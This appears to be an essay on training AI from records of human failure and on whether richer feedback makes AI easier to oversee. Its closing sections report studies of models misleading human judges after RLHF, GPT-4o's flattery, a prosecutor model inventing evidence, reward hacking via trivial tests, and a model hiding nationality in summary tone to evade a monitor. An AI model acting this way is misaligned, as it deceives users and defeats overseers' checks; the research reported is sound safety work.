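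Toniato and colleagues' second dataset did contain real experiments, from high-throughput screening, in which chemists try the same ingredients with many combinations of catalysts and solvents. A reaction counted as a success if it yielded more than 1% of the intended product. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the successes, reinforcement learning reached 64.4% accuracy and fine-tuning 61.0% on reactions also used to choose the training settings. On separate test reactions, where a correct answer among the model's ten best guesses counted, the figures were 44.1% and 42.7%. With all the successes, they were 89.1% and 87.7%. Real failures seem to have added about one to three percentage points.

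Larger screening datasets may help more. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* describes models trained on up to 100,000 reactions of one type. The models and chemists with PhDs chose promising Suzuki couplings, a common way of joining two molecules. When the models had found half of the reactions that worked, 87.1% of their choices were correct, compared with 60.8% for the chemists. The models could also predict outcomes in another laboratory dataset without further training. This is encouraging for unfamiliar problems, but the test covers the whole screening record, successes included, so it doesn't show how much the failures contributed.

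### Wrong answers in programming contests

In online programming contests, a website runs hidden tests on the programs people submit. The website keeps the programs that fail, and DeepMind used them to train AlphaCode, a system for solving contest problems. According to *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), the training set had 13,328 problems with an average of about 920 submissions each. Nearly two thirds of these submissions, almost 8 million programs, were wrong.

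Each record contained a program and a verdict on whether it was correct, but no explanation of what was wrong. DeepMind's researchers used the verdicts in two ways. They trained the model to predict whether each program was correct. They also added the line "CORRECT SOLUTION" or "INCORRECT SOLUTION" to the problem description and trained the model to write the program that followed. In contests, they always used "CORRECT SOLUTION". Chain of Hindsight later used "Good:" and "Bad:" in much the same way.

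The researchers tested these two changes in a version of AlphaCode with 1 billion parameters. For each of 117 new problems, the model generated many programs and submitted ten of those that passed the examples in the problem description. The table shows the share of problems it solved.

| Programs generated per problem | Without verdicts | With verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.8% | 10.6% |
| 10,000 | 13.7% | 16.6% |
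| 100,000 | 19.3% | 20.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 22.4% | 23.2% |

The verdicts helped most when the model generated few programs. For the two largest numbers of programs, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, so the difference there may be due to chance. One explanation is that the verdicts made correct programs more common, which matters less when the model can generate a million and discard the ones that fail the examples.

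The researchers added both uses of the verdict at once, so it isn't clear which helped. They also say the verdicts let them use data that could otherwise have misled the model. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on more programs, although in another test they found that extra solutions to the same problems helped less than extra problems.

The researchers also tried asking the trained model for an incorrect solution. It then solved fewer problems when limited to ten submissions, but no fewer when it could submit every program it had generated. They suggest that it wrote more programs that passed the examples but failed the hidden tests. Many human failures are probably like this, since contestants can check the examples before they submit. The model may have learned something about how people fail, although leaving out the line did not significantly change its results.

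The model was trained on each program separately, so it never learned how a contestant turned a failed submission into a successful one. It could have learned much more if the data had linked each failure to the contestant's later correction.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a process that combines artificial training data, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated improvement of answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the failed attempts come from the model rather than from people.

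### Failed demonstrations for robots

People often teach robots by demonstrating a task. They may fail several times before they manage a good demonstration, and researchers usually throw the failures away.

Grollman and Billard (2011), in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, used only failed demonstrations. They wanted a robot to stand a foam block on end and to launch a ball into a basket. For each task, a person guided the robot's arm through two failed attempts. The robot then practised by itself while cameras measured how close it came to succeeding.

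Their method assumes that people are trying to do the task and to correct their errors. If two attempts agree on part of a movement, that part is probably right. If they differ, both are probably wrong there, and the robot should try something else. The amount of exploration at each point is

ε = 1 − 1 / (1 + V)

where V measures how much the movements vary. If the attempts are identical, ε is 0 and the robot copies them. If V is 1, ε is 0.5, and if V is 9, it is 0.9, so the robot moves further from what the person did.

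This can locate a mistake without anyone marking it. If two pupils solving the $80 problem both raise the price to $100 but then disagree about the size of the cut, the mistake is probably in the cut. But if both calculate the cut from the old price, their agreement would count as evidence that they were right.

The researchers compared this with a method that varied the whole movement equally. The table shows the average number of tries before the first success, with standard deviations.

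| Learner | Foam block | Basket |
|---|---|---|
| Robot exploring where people's attempts differed | 4.3 ± 0.5 | 7.7 ± 0.6 |
| Robot exploring the whole movement | 4.6 ± 2.2 | 11.0 ± 5.3 |
| People | 5.2 ± 3.1 | 3.5 ± 1.7 |

Learning was more predictable when it used the differences between attempts, but the basket results come from only three pairs of demonstrations. Both robots also began with the same failures, so the experiment doesn't show whether failures are better than no demonstrations.

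*Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* describes a more direct test with a robot learning to play ping pong. The robot learned faster starting from people's failed attempts than from a random strategy, especially when it had to control more aspects of the movement. It eventually played more reliably than any of the people who had taught it. A failed attempt can be a useful starting point, probably because it is already close to a movement that works.

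Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, combined successes with failures. They wanted a robot to approach people without bumping into anyone or standing too close. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of behaviour and then trains the robot to maximise it. The reward here is a weighted sum of features, such as how often the robot is right next to a person. Successful runs show which behaviour to match. Failed runs add a second weight for each feature:

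extra weight = (robot's current average − average in failed runs) / λ

Suppose the failed runs spend an average of 10 steps next to a person and the robot currently spends 2. If λ is 4, the extra weight is −2, so training discourages standing next to people. Training starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and then lowers it.

A failed run may be wrong throughout or in just one respect. In one simulation, the failed runs correctly reached the target but also hit an obstacle. The method still learned better than the standard one, which used only successes, because the successful runs also reached the target and so preserved that behaviour. In another simulation, failures still helped when the researchers increased the number of starting positions for successful runs from 5 to 2,000. In the first chemistry experiment, by contrast, fine-tuning became the better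 choice when there were ten times as many successes.

For a more realistic test, the researchers recorded an expert driving a robot 47 times. For safety, they collected 59 failures in a simulator, where someone deliberately drove into people, followed them or stood beside them. They used the two sets to build artificial drivers with known rewards, then tested how well each method could learn from those drivers. Including the failures considerably improved the robot's good behaviour but made little difference to how well it avoided bad behaviour. The researchers had not yet tested the learned behaviour on a real robot.

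Staged failures are cheap and safe to produce, and they are easier to interpret than ordinary failures because the person staging them knew what they were doing wrong. However, they include only mistakes that someone has thought of.

These early methods need a lot of help from people. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out that Grollman and Billard's approach requires someone to sort failures by whether they overshoot the goal or fall short. Shiarlis and colleagues' method requires success and failure labels and a list of relevant features. *TW-CRL* (2025) also learns from successes and failures, but adds information about when events happened in each attempt.

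*Track-and-Complete* (2026) describes how a humanoid robot can learn from one video of a person failing. The robot copies the movement up to the point where it stops being useful. A model that processes images and text infers what the person was trying to do and creates a reward for finishing the task, which guides the rest of the training. This is similar to hiding the wrong steps of a failed solution, except that the robot must also work out the missing ending. Other recent work, such as *Failing Forward* (2026), uses failures that the robot's own model generates.

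### What the failures were compared with

None of these four experiments included preference labels, so they don't show whether human failure records are better than preference labels at equal cost. Toniato and colleagues compared training that used failures with training on successes, as did Shiarlis and colleagues. Grollman and Billard compared two ways of exploring from the same failures, and Li and colleagues compared versions of AlphaCode.

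The experiments also don't test whether explaining people's failed attempts makes them more useful. Most of the records contain only an attempt and a verdict, like a pupil's solution to the $80 problem marked "wrong". AlphaCode's training data included no explanation of why a program failed, and in the screening data a yield of 1% or less counted as a failure whatever the cause.

Anyone making a comparison at equal cost would also have to decide what to count. The cost of a failure record depends heavily on whether the attempt would have happened anyway. DeepMind didn't have to pay for the failed programs it used to train AlphaCode, because contestants had written them for their own reasons. The Haverford chemists had already done their experiments but had to transcribe the notes. Someone had to spend time staging the robot failures.

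### When the mistake isn't the model's

Suppose a pupil solving the $80 problem works out the 25% cut from the old price and writes that the cut is $20. A model can learn from this mistake if it gives "$20" a probability of 60% at that point, but it has almost nothing to correct if the probability is 0.1%. The penalty that Zhu, Xia and colleagues used for failed attempts would push against "$20" about 240 times more weakly in the second case.

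Such a model also wouldn't learn much from imitating the page with the wrong step hidden, since it can already do the other steps. Imitating the whole page could even teach it a new mistake.

The model could also work out by itself everything the pupil's page shows about percentages. Suppose instead that the prices come from a real shop. The owner raises a price from $80 to $100 and loses customers, then cuts it by 25% to $75, but the customers don't come back. The arithmetic is correct, and no calculation could have predicted the result. The record is evidence against the idea that a lower price will win back lost customers, and it's useful even to a model that would never have made the same attempt.

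A model that predicts reactions can learn from failed ones without imitating the chemist, so it hardly matters whether it would have chosen the same experiments. Chemists' choices still affect what the model learns, because it learns little about combinations that nobody tries. In Toniato and colleagues' screening data, only 9 of 130 high-yield products had a failed counterpart made from the same ingredients, which left few direct comparisons to learn from.

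Contest programs fall somewhere in between. One may fail because of a typing error, which teaches nothing to a model that rarely makes such errors. Another may use a sensible approach that is too slow for large inputs, which is a fact about the problem. But a model can discover that quickly by running the program, whereas finding out that a reaction fails takes laboratory time and materials. Failures are most worth recording when repeating them would take a lot of time or materials.

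Slips also become less useful as models improve. AlphaCode finished around the middle in ten contests in 2021, so its opponents probably still made many mistakes that were relevant to it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reported gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest. An average contestant's typing errors are unlikely to help such systems, although the contestant's failed approaches might.

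For robots, it also matters whose body made the failed attempt. In Grollman and Billard's work, people taught the robot by moving its arm, so the failures were movements the robot could make. Movements in a video of a person have to be converted to a body with different joints and proportions. If the person drops a box because their fingers are tired, the robot may have no reason to change its grip.

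Marking homework is one job for which people's mistakes are exactly the right data. A program that does it has to recognise pupils' mistakes, including those it would never make itself, so the page that ends in $80 is useful even to a model that always gets the answer right.

### A null result or a botched test

A recorded result can mislead if the experiment didn't test what it was meant to test. Suppose the shop owner makes the pupil's mistake and takes 25% of the old $80 price from $100. The new price is $80, a cut of only 20%. The customers stay away, and the owner writes, "A 25% cut doesn't bring them back," though the shop never tried a 25% cut. The record is misleading if it contains only that conclusion, but if it also includes both prices, a reader can treat the result as evidence about a 20% cut.

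An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before the trial there is a 50% chance that a 25% cut would win customers back. If it wouldn't, a trial shows no recovery 95% of the time. If it would, a sound trial still shows no recovery 20% of the time, and a botched one 90%. The table shows what a reader should believe after a trial with no recovery.

| Kind of trial | Chance of missing a real effect | Remaining chance that the cut works |
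|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 17% |
| Botched | 90% | 49% |
| Equally likely to be either | 55% | 37% |

A null result is strong evidence against an idea if the trial was sound, but almost no evidence if it was botched. A model that treats all three trials as equally reliable failures will dismiss some ideas that nobody has properly tested.

Lee similarly concludes that a null result from a well-designed experiment is almost always informative, but that a mistake in method is worth publishing only if it is common enough that a warning would prevent others from repeating it. For a model, this means that training on a null result should change what it predicts about the world, while training on a mistake in method should change how it designs or judges experiments.

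Records of failed attempts often leave out the details needed to tell different kinds of failure apart. Toniato and colleagues note that the chemical literature often doesn't say whether the ingredients failed to react or produced something unexpected. Chemists quoted in Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments* want reports to include more low-yield reactions and the experimental details that authors usually take for granted.

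The same problem arises with abandoned proofs. If a mathematician gave up after finding a counterexample to a key step, the record can save others from trying to prove that step, but if they ran out of time, the approach may still work. Unless the record includes the reason, a model can't learn from it whether to avoid the approach or continue it.

Lee proposes, but has not run, an experiment to test whether this distinction helps language models. The models would predict the results of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials from information available when each trial began. Some would see no other trials, while others would see related successes, related failures, or both. A final group would see both, with an analysis of why each failure happened. Lee expects this last group to do best, and expects models that see only successes to do worse than those that see no other trials. Because the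 models would read these records in their prompts, the experiment would test whether the information is useful, but not whether training on it works.

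## Where could records of human failure come from, and do AI systems need them?

AI developers can't freely read most records of human failure, which are in places such as laboratory notebooks, discarded drafts and companies' internal messages. In 2026, developers were buying such material from companies that had closed, and users' conversations with chatbots are another source. AI systems don't seem to need a public archive of failed proofs to do important mathematics, since they proved several famous conjectures in 2026 without one. The case for human records is stronger in fields where a failure takes months or a lot of money to reproduce.

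### What journals leave out

Lee collects several estimates of how strongly the scientific literature favours success. The clearest is from psychology, where 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the outcome.

If the true success rate is 44% and journals publish every positive result, they would have to publish only about 1 in 30 negative results for 96% of published results to be positive. The real share of negative results that get published is probably higher, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for ideas they are less sure about.

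Some failures are published but look like successes. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the usual numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on comparisons with weak competitors. An archive of unpublished failures wouldn't correct articles like these.

Lee suspects that models trained on this literature overestimate how often experiments succeed. The clinical trials in Lee's proposed experiment on failure records could also test this, by checking whether the models are too optimistic about the trials that failed. Lee hasn't run this test either. It would need trials that ended after the models were trained, since the models may otherwise have read the results.

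A model can also learn the overall failure rate without training on reports of individual failures. Lee notes that over 90% of drug candidates that enter clinical trials never win approval, a figure from the published literature. That figure doesn't show which approaches failed or why, which the missing reports would add.

Scientists had a practical reason not to publish failed experiments, because finding someone else's report could take more effort than repeating the experiment. Lee argues that language models remove this obstacle, since they can search far more text than any person. This is a good argument for publishing failures, but not necessarily for training on them, because a model could look up the relevant report when a scientist plans an experiment. Lee also warns that many careless failure reports might be worse than the current lack of reports, and doesn't say how to persuade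 busy researchers to write good ones.

### Failed proofs

Mathematicians publish even less about their failures. In *Learning the Mathematical Process*, a December 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes spending weeks on a theorem and then writing up only the last day's work.

Fortnow imagines giving every mathematician a camera to record all their conversations and writing, especially the ideas that don't work out. But Fortnow doubts this would be enough to train a machine, because most breakthroughs happen in people's heads, and mathematicians can rarely explain where a clever idea came from. Machines may have to learn from their own failures, as graduate students do.

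This is a strong objection to using recordings to teach inspiration, but a weaker one to recording failures. A mathematician may not know why an approach occurred to them, but often knows why they gave it up and can write the reason down in a few lines.

Under the post, one reader recalled that the mathematician Terence Tao had called several times for a database of failed attempts that could be used to train AI for research. Tao is less direct in a podcast interview with Patel, *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*. He says that Kepler had to go through many ideas to find the laws of planetary motion, and bets that there were many he "didn't even publish at all because they just didn't fit".

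Tao also thinks that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, so the hard part now is testing them and recognising dead ends. If so, a database of failures would be more useful for ruling out ideas than for suggesting them.

### Buying the records of closed companies

Office workers leave a much fuller record than mathematicians, and that record is now for sale. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026) reports that AI companies have already used most of the information on the internet and now want internal chats, emails, recordings of video meetings and histories of code changes.

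Buyers of companies' internal data can move quickly. In June 2026 the startup Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would acquire it. Eight days later Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, offered Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, up to $300,000 for its internal data, according to 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news report. The offer covered Slack messages, code records, project plans, files and meeting transcripts. Greenwald turned down this offer and several similar ones.

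Most deals are smaller. SimpleClosure, a company that helps startups shut down, also sells their data. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* puts the typical price at $10,000 to $100,000 for a company's chats, emails and code. By October 2026, SimpleClosure's sales platform had handled more than 150 deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's investigation. One founder, Keelan Miskell, got about $25,000 for a crypto startup's code and expected roughly $15,000 more for its workplace data.

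The sale of Spirit Airlines' internal data was much larger. Outlook Business reports that the airline shut down in May 2026 and that Google offered $10 million for the data, beating Mercor's bid of $7.5 million. A judge approved the sale on 17 November, according to *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Google plans to train AI models on the data.

Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) lists about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, but no passenger profiles. The SmarterArticles blog post *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026) reports that a later court filing counted about 1.9 billion emails and 664 million chat items. Google therefore paid at most 0.4 to 1.7 cents per message, depending on the count, since the price also covered roughly 30 million lines of code. That is far less than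 a written comment from a paid annotator costs.

### How much failure is in a work archive?

A single fault can leave records in several of a company's systems. In an example from 财联社, an employee who can't log in to a website files a ticket with the IT department. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, someone emails the solution, and the code-hosting site GitHub stores the change that fixed it. Together these records contain the failure, the diagnosis, the repair and much of the work in between.

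Code histories are an especially promising source of failure records. They can include false starts, changes that programmers later reversed, reviewers' warnings, and tickets that explain a strange workaround. Unlike AlphaCode's training data, they link failures to their corrections, and they often include the reason for the change.

Some buyers seek out records of human failure. According to SmarterArticles, the AI training company Turing buys closed startups' entire private code collections, design documents and testing logs through Project Lazarus. In June 2026 Google also invited some makers of popular Android apps to sell it access to their code, including archived projects.

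But a failed company's records can contain mostly successful work. Spirit closed because of debt, fuel costs and unsuccessful fundraising, while its staff presumably did most of their daily work successfully. A buyer who wants the failures has to find them among hundreds of millions of ordinary messages, where nobody has marked the point at which a team went wrong. The person who noticed the mistake may also have mentioned it only in conversation, leaving no written record.

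Even then, the model may never read about the mistakes. Surge AI, another data company, buys archives to build "reinforcement-learning gyms", simulated workplaces where AI agents practise. The login fault could become a task in such a gym. The archive would supply a realistic problem, the broken website, and a way to check the fix. The agent would make its own wrong guesses, and the training signal could still be a verdict on the outcome.

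Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic considered spending $1 billion on these gyms in one year. Nick Heiner, who leads the work at Surge, values variety and depth over volume, so one company's Slack history can be worth more to him than another's Slack, emails and calendars combined. He also looks for disagreements and judgement calls, which a record of smooth, routine work would lack.

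Protege, a company that helps businesses sell their data, handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025. Buyers seem to expect the data to be useful, but MIT Technology Review found no company that had published a test comparing real work records with other training data. A useful test would also have to separate the failures in an archive from the rest.

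### What users tell chatbots

Chatbot developers also receive records of failure from their users, without buying them from a broker. One conversation can record both a user's failed attempt and the user's correction of the model. Suppose a pupil pastes in the four steps that end in $80 and asks what went wrong. The log now contains the pupil's failed attempt. If the chatbot wrongly blames step 2 and the pupil replies that the price really was $100 after the rise, the log also contains a correction of the model's mistake.

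Longer chatbot conversations can include how a failure was fixed. A programmer might paste in an error message, try the chatbot's suggestion, report that the program still crashes, and then write that the cause was a misspelled file name. That exchange records two failed attempts, their results and a diagnosis, although the programmer only wanted a working program. People tend to ask for help when they are stuck, so these logs probably contain more failure per page than a company's emails.

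However, the record often ends before showing whether the advice worked. Users who solve their problem have little reason to report back, and those who give up rarely explain why. If the programmer's last message had been "still crashes", a reader couldn't tell whether the next suggestion worked. A developer could run the code to find out, but has no such test for advice about a difficult colleague.

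Users may not realise that they are supplying training data. In March 2026 GitHub changed its terms so that it could train on individuals' interactions with Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opted out. It said it didn't use private code stored on the site. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) raises the concern that a chatbot could use people's fears and private details to persuade them or keep them talking. Few rules directly govern this, so users depend on companies' promises about how they will use the data.

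### Consent and lost context

Employees have even less say, because their employer makes the sale. The law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa told MIT Technology Review that no US federal law bans employers from selling workers' data, and that employers should have to get workers' express consent. The proceeds usually go to senior creditors and investors rather than to the employees who wrote the messages.

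A company's records also contain information about people who never worked there. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, has discussed buying customer records from defunct startups, according to *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin notes that in Europe, a closed company can't sell data it never had the right to sell. Individuals also get offers. Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes* describes one made to a journalist, whose notes might well record failed leads but might also identify confidential sources.

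In August 2026, the union for Spirit's flight attendants objected in court that the privacy terms didn't adequately cover sensitive information, according to Hong (2026), *‘Adding insult to injury’*. It withdrew the objection in November, after Google agreed to have an independent assessor review the de-identified data and promised not to try to identify anyone. Google also agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identity documents, and safety and disciplinary records.

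An airline's safety and disciplinary records probably contain its most careful descriptions of what went wrong and why. Excluding them protects the employees but may also remove some of the best failure records in the archive.

Removing names can also make a diagnosis meaningless. Suppose the employee in the login example had recently changed surname, and the website still expected the old one. If a program replaces every surname with the word NAME, the engineers' explanation becomes "the site has NAME, but it should be NAME". Giving each surname its own invented replacement would preserve the explanation, but using those replacements consistently also makes it easier to link everything a person wrote and work out who they are.

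SimpleClosure removes all personally identifiable information before a sale, according to beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*, which quotes Forbes. Arjun Bhatnagar, who runs a consumer privacy company, doubts that this protection lasts. He told Smalley that whenever someone copies, licenses or steals a dataset, somebody finds a way to connect the data points.

Lawmakers in Washington state want to go further. Their Worker Data Privacy Act would prohibit sales of workplace records even with names removed, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. The ban would protect the many workers who have no union to negotiate for them. It could also block the sale of useful failure records that pose little risk, such as a log of failed software tests with an engineer's comments.

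### Do models need these records?

Mathematics provides a partial test of whether AI systems need records of human failure, because they solved famous problems in 2026 although nobody had built a comprehensive public archive of failed proofs. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that the company's AI, Claude, had found the proof.

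In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

These results show that models can make major discoveries in mathematics before people publish their failures on a large scale. They also suggest that Fortnow's cameras weren't necessary, regardless of how mathematicians think.

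A likely reason is that models can generate their own failures. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. When Lean rejects a step, it reports where the problem is and usually gives some indication of what is wrong. A model that works with Lean can therefore collect many failed attempts with the errors already located, all of them mistakes the model actually makes. This is close to Fortnow's suggestion that machines learn from endless failure, but outsiders don't know how much this kind of practice contributed to the proofs.

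As long as developers keep their training data secret, the proofs can't show that models produced them without human failure records. Even without a public archive, a developer could have paid mathematicians to write down their dead ends for a private one. The models have probably also trained on scattered accounts of failure, such as withdrawn papers, online discussions and surveys that explain why an approach can't work.

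Human experience of failure can also reach a model through its user. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. When mathematicians use a sentence or two to steer a model away from an unpromising idea, they may be passing on what they learned from years of unpublished failures.

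Even if the models had no such help, an archive might have made the work faster or cheaper. Testing this would require comparing similar models with and without the records, including on problems they fail to solve. Companies have good reason to announce the conjectures their models prove but little reason to list the ones they fail to prove, so the published results of AI research may have the same bias that Lee describes in human science.

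The results also provide little evidence about fields without an automatic checker, such as medicine, where a model can't run a thousand clinical trials the way it can try a thousand proofs in Lean.

Kepler could invent theories about the planets quickly, such as the idea that the five regular solids determine the spacing of the orbits. But he needed Tycho Brahe's decades of observations to discover that this theory was off by about 10%. He couldn't have found the error by inventing more theories or by keeping a complete record of the ones he had discarded.

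## Does richer feedback make AI systems easier to oversee?

Feedback on how a model does a task can discourage misconduct that judging its results would reward, but usually only if someone can recognise the misconduct. MONA, a DeepMind training method, prevents some tricks that overseers can't detect, but it may reduce performance. Training on examples of bad behaviour can cause the behaviour to spread beyond the examples. Marking the examples as bad reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

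### When the judge can't check the answer

A preference label rewards whatever convinces the labeller, which may be a good answer or a persuasive wrong one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers more persuasive. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer, or ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers and programs as correct.

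| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval of the models' answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but their accuracy barely improved. After training, the question-answering model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed.

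In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later reported serious problems in the training code. The code cut passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened text didn't contain enough information to answer 86–88% of the questions, so the policy usually had to guess. Because the reward model received none of the passage, the policy could then raise its score only through the way it argued.

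Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two question-answering experiments with the full passages, a newer model, and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the model's reward rose, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or the order in which it wrote its answer and argument. They didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues told them that the omission of information was deliberate, because hurried people can't check long texts.

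That is a fair description of many human judges, but a developer would normally let the policy read the passage. The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, and better evidence of what happens when a model can't find the right answer and its judge can't check.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

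Users in a small trial liked the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. The testers' comments gave a vague warning of a problem that the ratings didn't show. Nobody identified the problem as flattery during this testing, and OpenAI might have found a clear diagnosis harder to overrule.

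*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave more than 80% of a model's answers the highest rating. In a test with a marketplace scenario, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements.

### Penalising the method as well as rewarding the result

A more detailed label can distinguish a good argument from a manipulative one that is equally persuasive. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using historical trials from London's Old Bailey. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a larger model, the juror, to convict. The prosecutor was supposed to use only evidence from a given list, which made invented evidence easier to identify.

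At first the reward depended almost entirely on how much the juror's belief in a conviction rose. After 100 training steps against a sceptical juror, the prosecutor invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. It also invented more claims when playing an estate agent or a nutritionist, although it had trained only as a prosecutor.

Honest tactics such as logical argument also tended to go with larger changes in belief. The reward simply didn't distinguish them from dishonest ones. Wei, Desai and colleagues therefore had a language model check each trial for 11 forbidden tactics, including false information and threats, and changed the reward to

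final belief − initial belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

plus a small bonus for the correct format. Suppose a juror starts with a belief of 0.1. A prosecutor who raises it to 0.9 with two forbidden tactics earned 0.8 under the old reward but earns 0.2 under the new one. An honest prosecutor who raises it to 0.5 earns 0.4 either way, and now does better than the dishonest one.

After 200 steps, the new reward reduced the number of forbidden tactics by 55–57%. But it increased the juror's change in belief by only about 25%, compared with 76% and 132% for the two models in the original experiment. Training first on honest arguments from a stronger model improved the balance between persuasion and forbidden tactics for both models. Without the penalty, good examples and written instructions helped at first, but the models soon returned to forbidden tactics.

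This is good evidence that labelling the method as well as the result helps. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the same language model supplied the penalties and counted the remaining offences. A prosecutor that had learned to hide its tactics from that model would have looked honest. Threats and other pressure declined more than distortions of the evidence, which may be harder to detect or to train away.

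The researchers also trained the prosecutor to recognise when it had made something up. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many forbidden tactics as before. So correctly identifying a bad behaviour may not stop a model from repeating it if the reward still favours it.

### Supervising the process

Some researchers propose supervising an AI system's work step by step as a general approach to safety. People would divide a task into steps they understand and judge whether each step was sensible. A literature review, for example, might involve finding studies, checking whether each was a randomised trial, and discarding those with a high risk of bias.

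Some tasks have results that arrive too late to use as labels or can't be measured. For example, it is impractical to wait 30 years to label a forecast about a policy. But people often trust work before they see its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

The other concern is that a powerful system might find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the task. Training on results rewards the system for disabling a sensor or deceiving an inspector if that raises its score. A system has less incentive to learn such a plan if each of its parts has a job that people understand and is rewarded for doing that job well.

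The main practical objection to supervising each step is that training a whole system for a result usually produces more of that result. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced earlier ones built from hand-designed steps. A company that supervises each step may therefore lose to one that doesn't. Designing and checking a complicated process also takes human effort, which might be better spent on defining the desired result more carefully.

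Labelling each step does not by itself stop a model from pursuing results. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step based on later rewards as well as the step's own reward, so a model can learn to take an early step that makes a later check easier to pass.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove this incentive. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It changes what training tries to maximise at each step:

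- Ordinary reinforcement learning: the reward for this step + the expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: the reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The approval is a forecast of how useful the step will be. The overseer can think as far ahead as they like, but must not base the approval on what happened next. A model can still learn long plans if the overseer can see why each step is promising. The training does not reward plans that could be justified only by their results.

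In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model rewarded tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the difficult cases. As an invented example, suppose easy and thorough tests both earn 0.9, and the program then earns 1.0 on the easy tests or 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, giving 1.9 for easy tests and 1.5 for thorough ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is 0.9 either way, so it doesn't favour easy ones.

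The real models behaved much like this. The model with ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. The MONA model received a lower reward in training, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor looked for mentions of nationality and found almost none.

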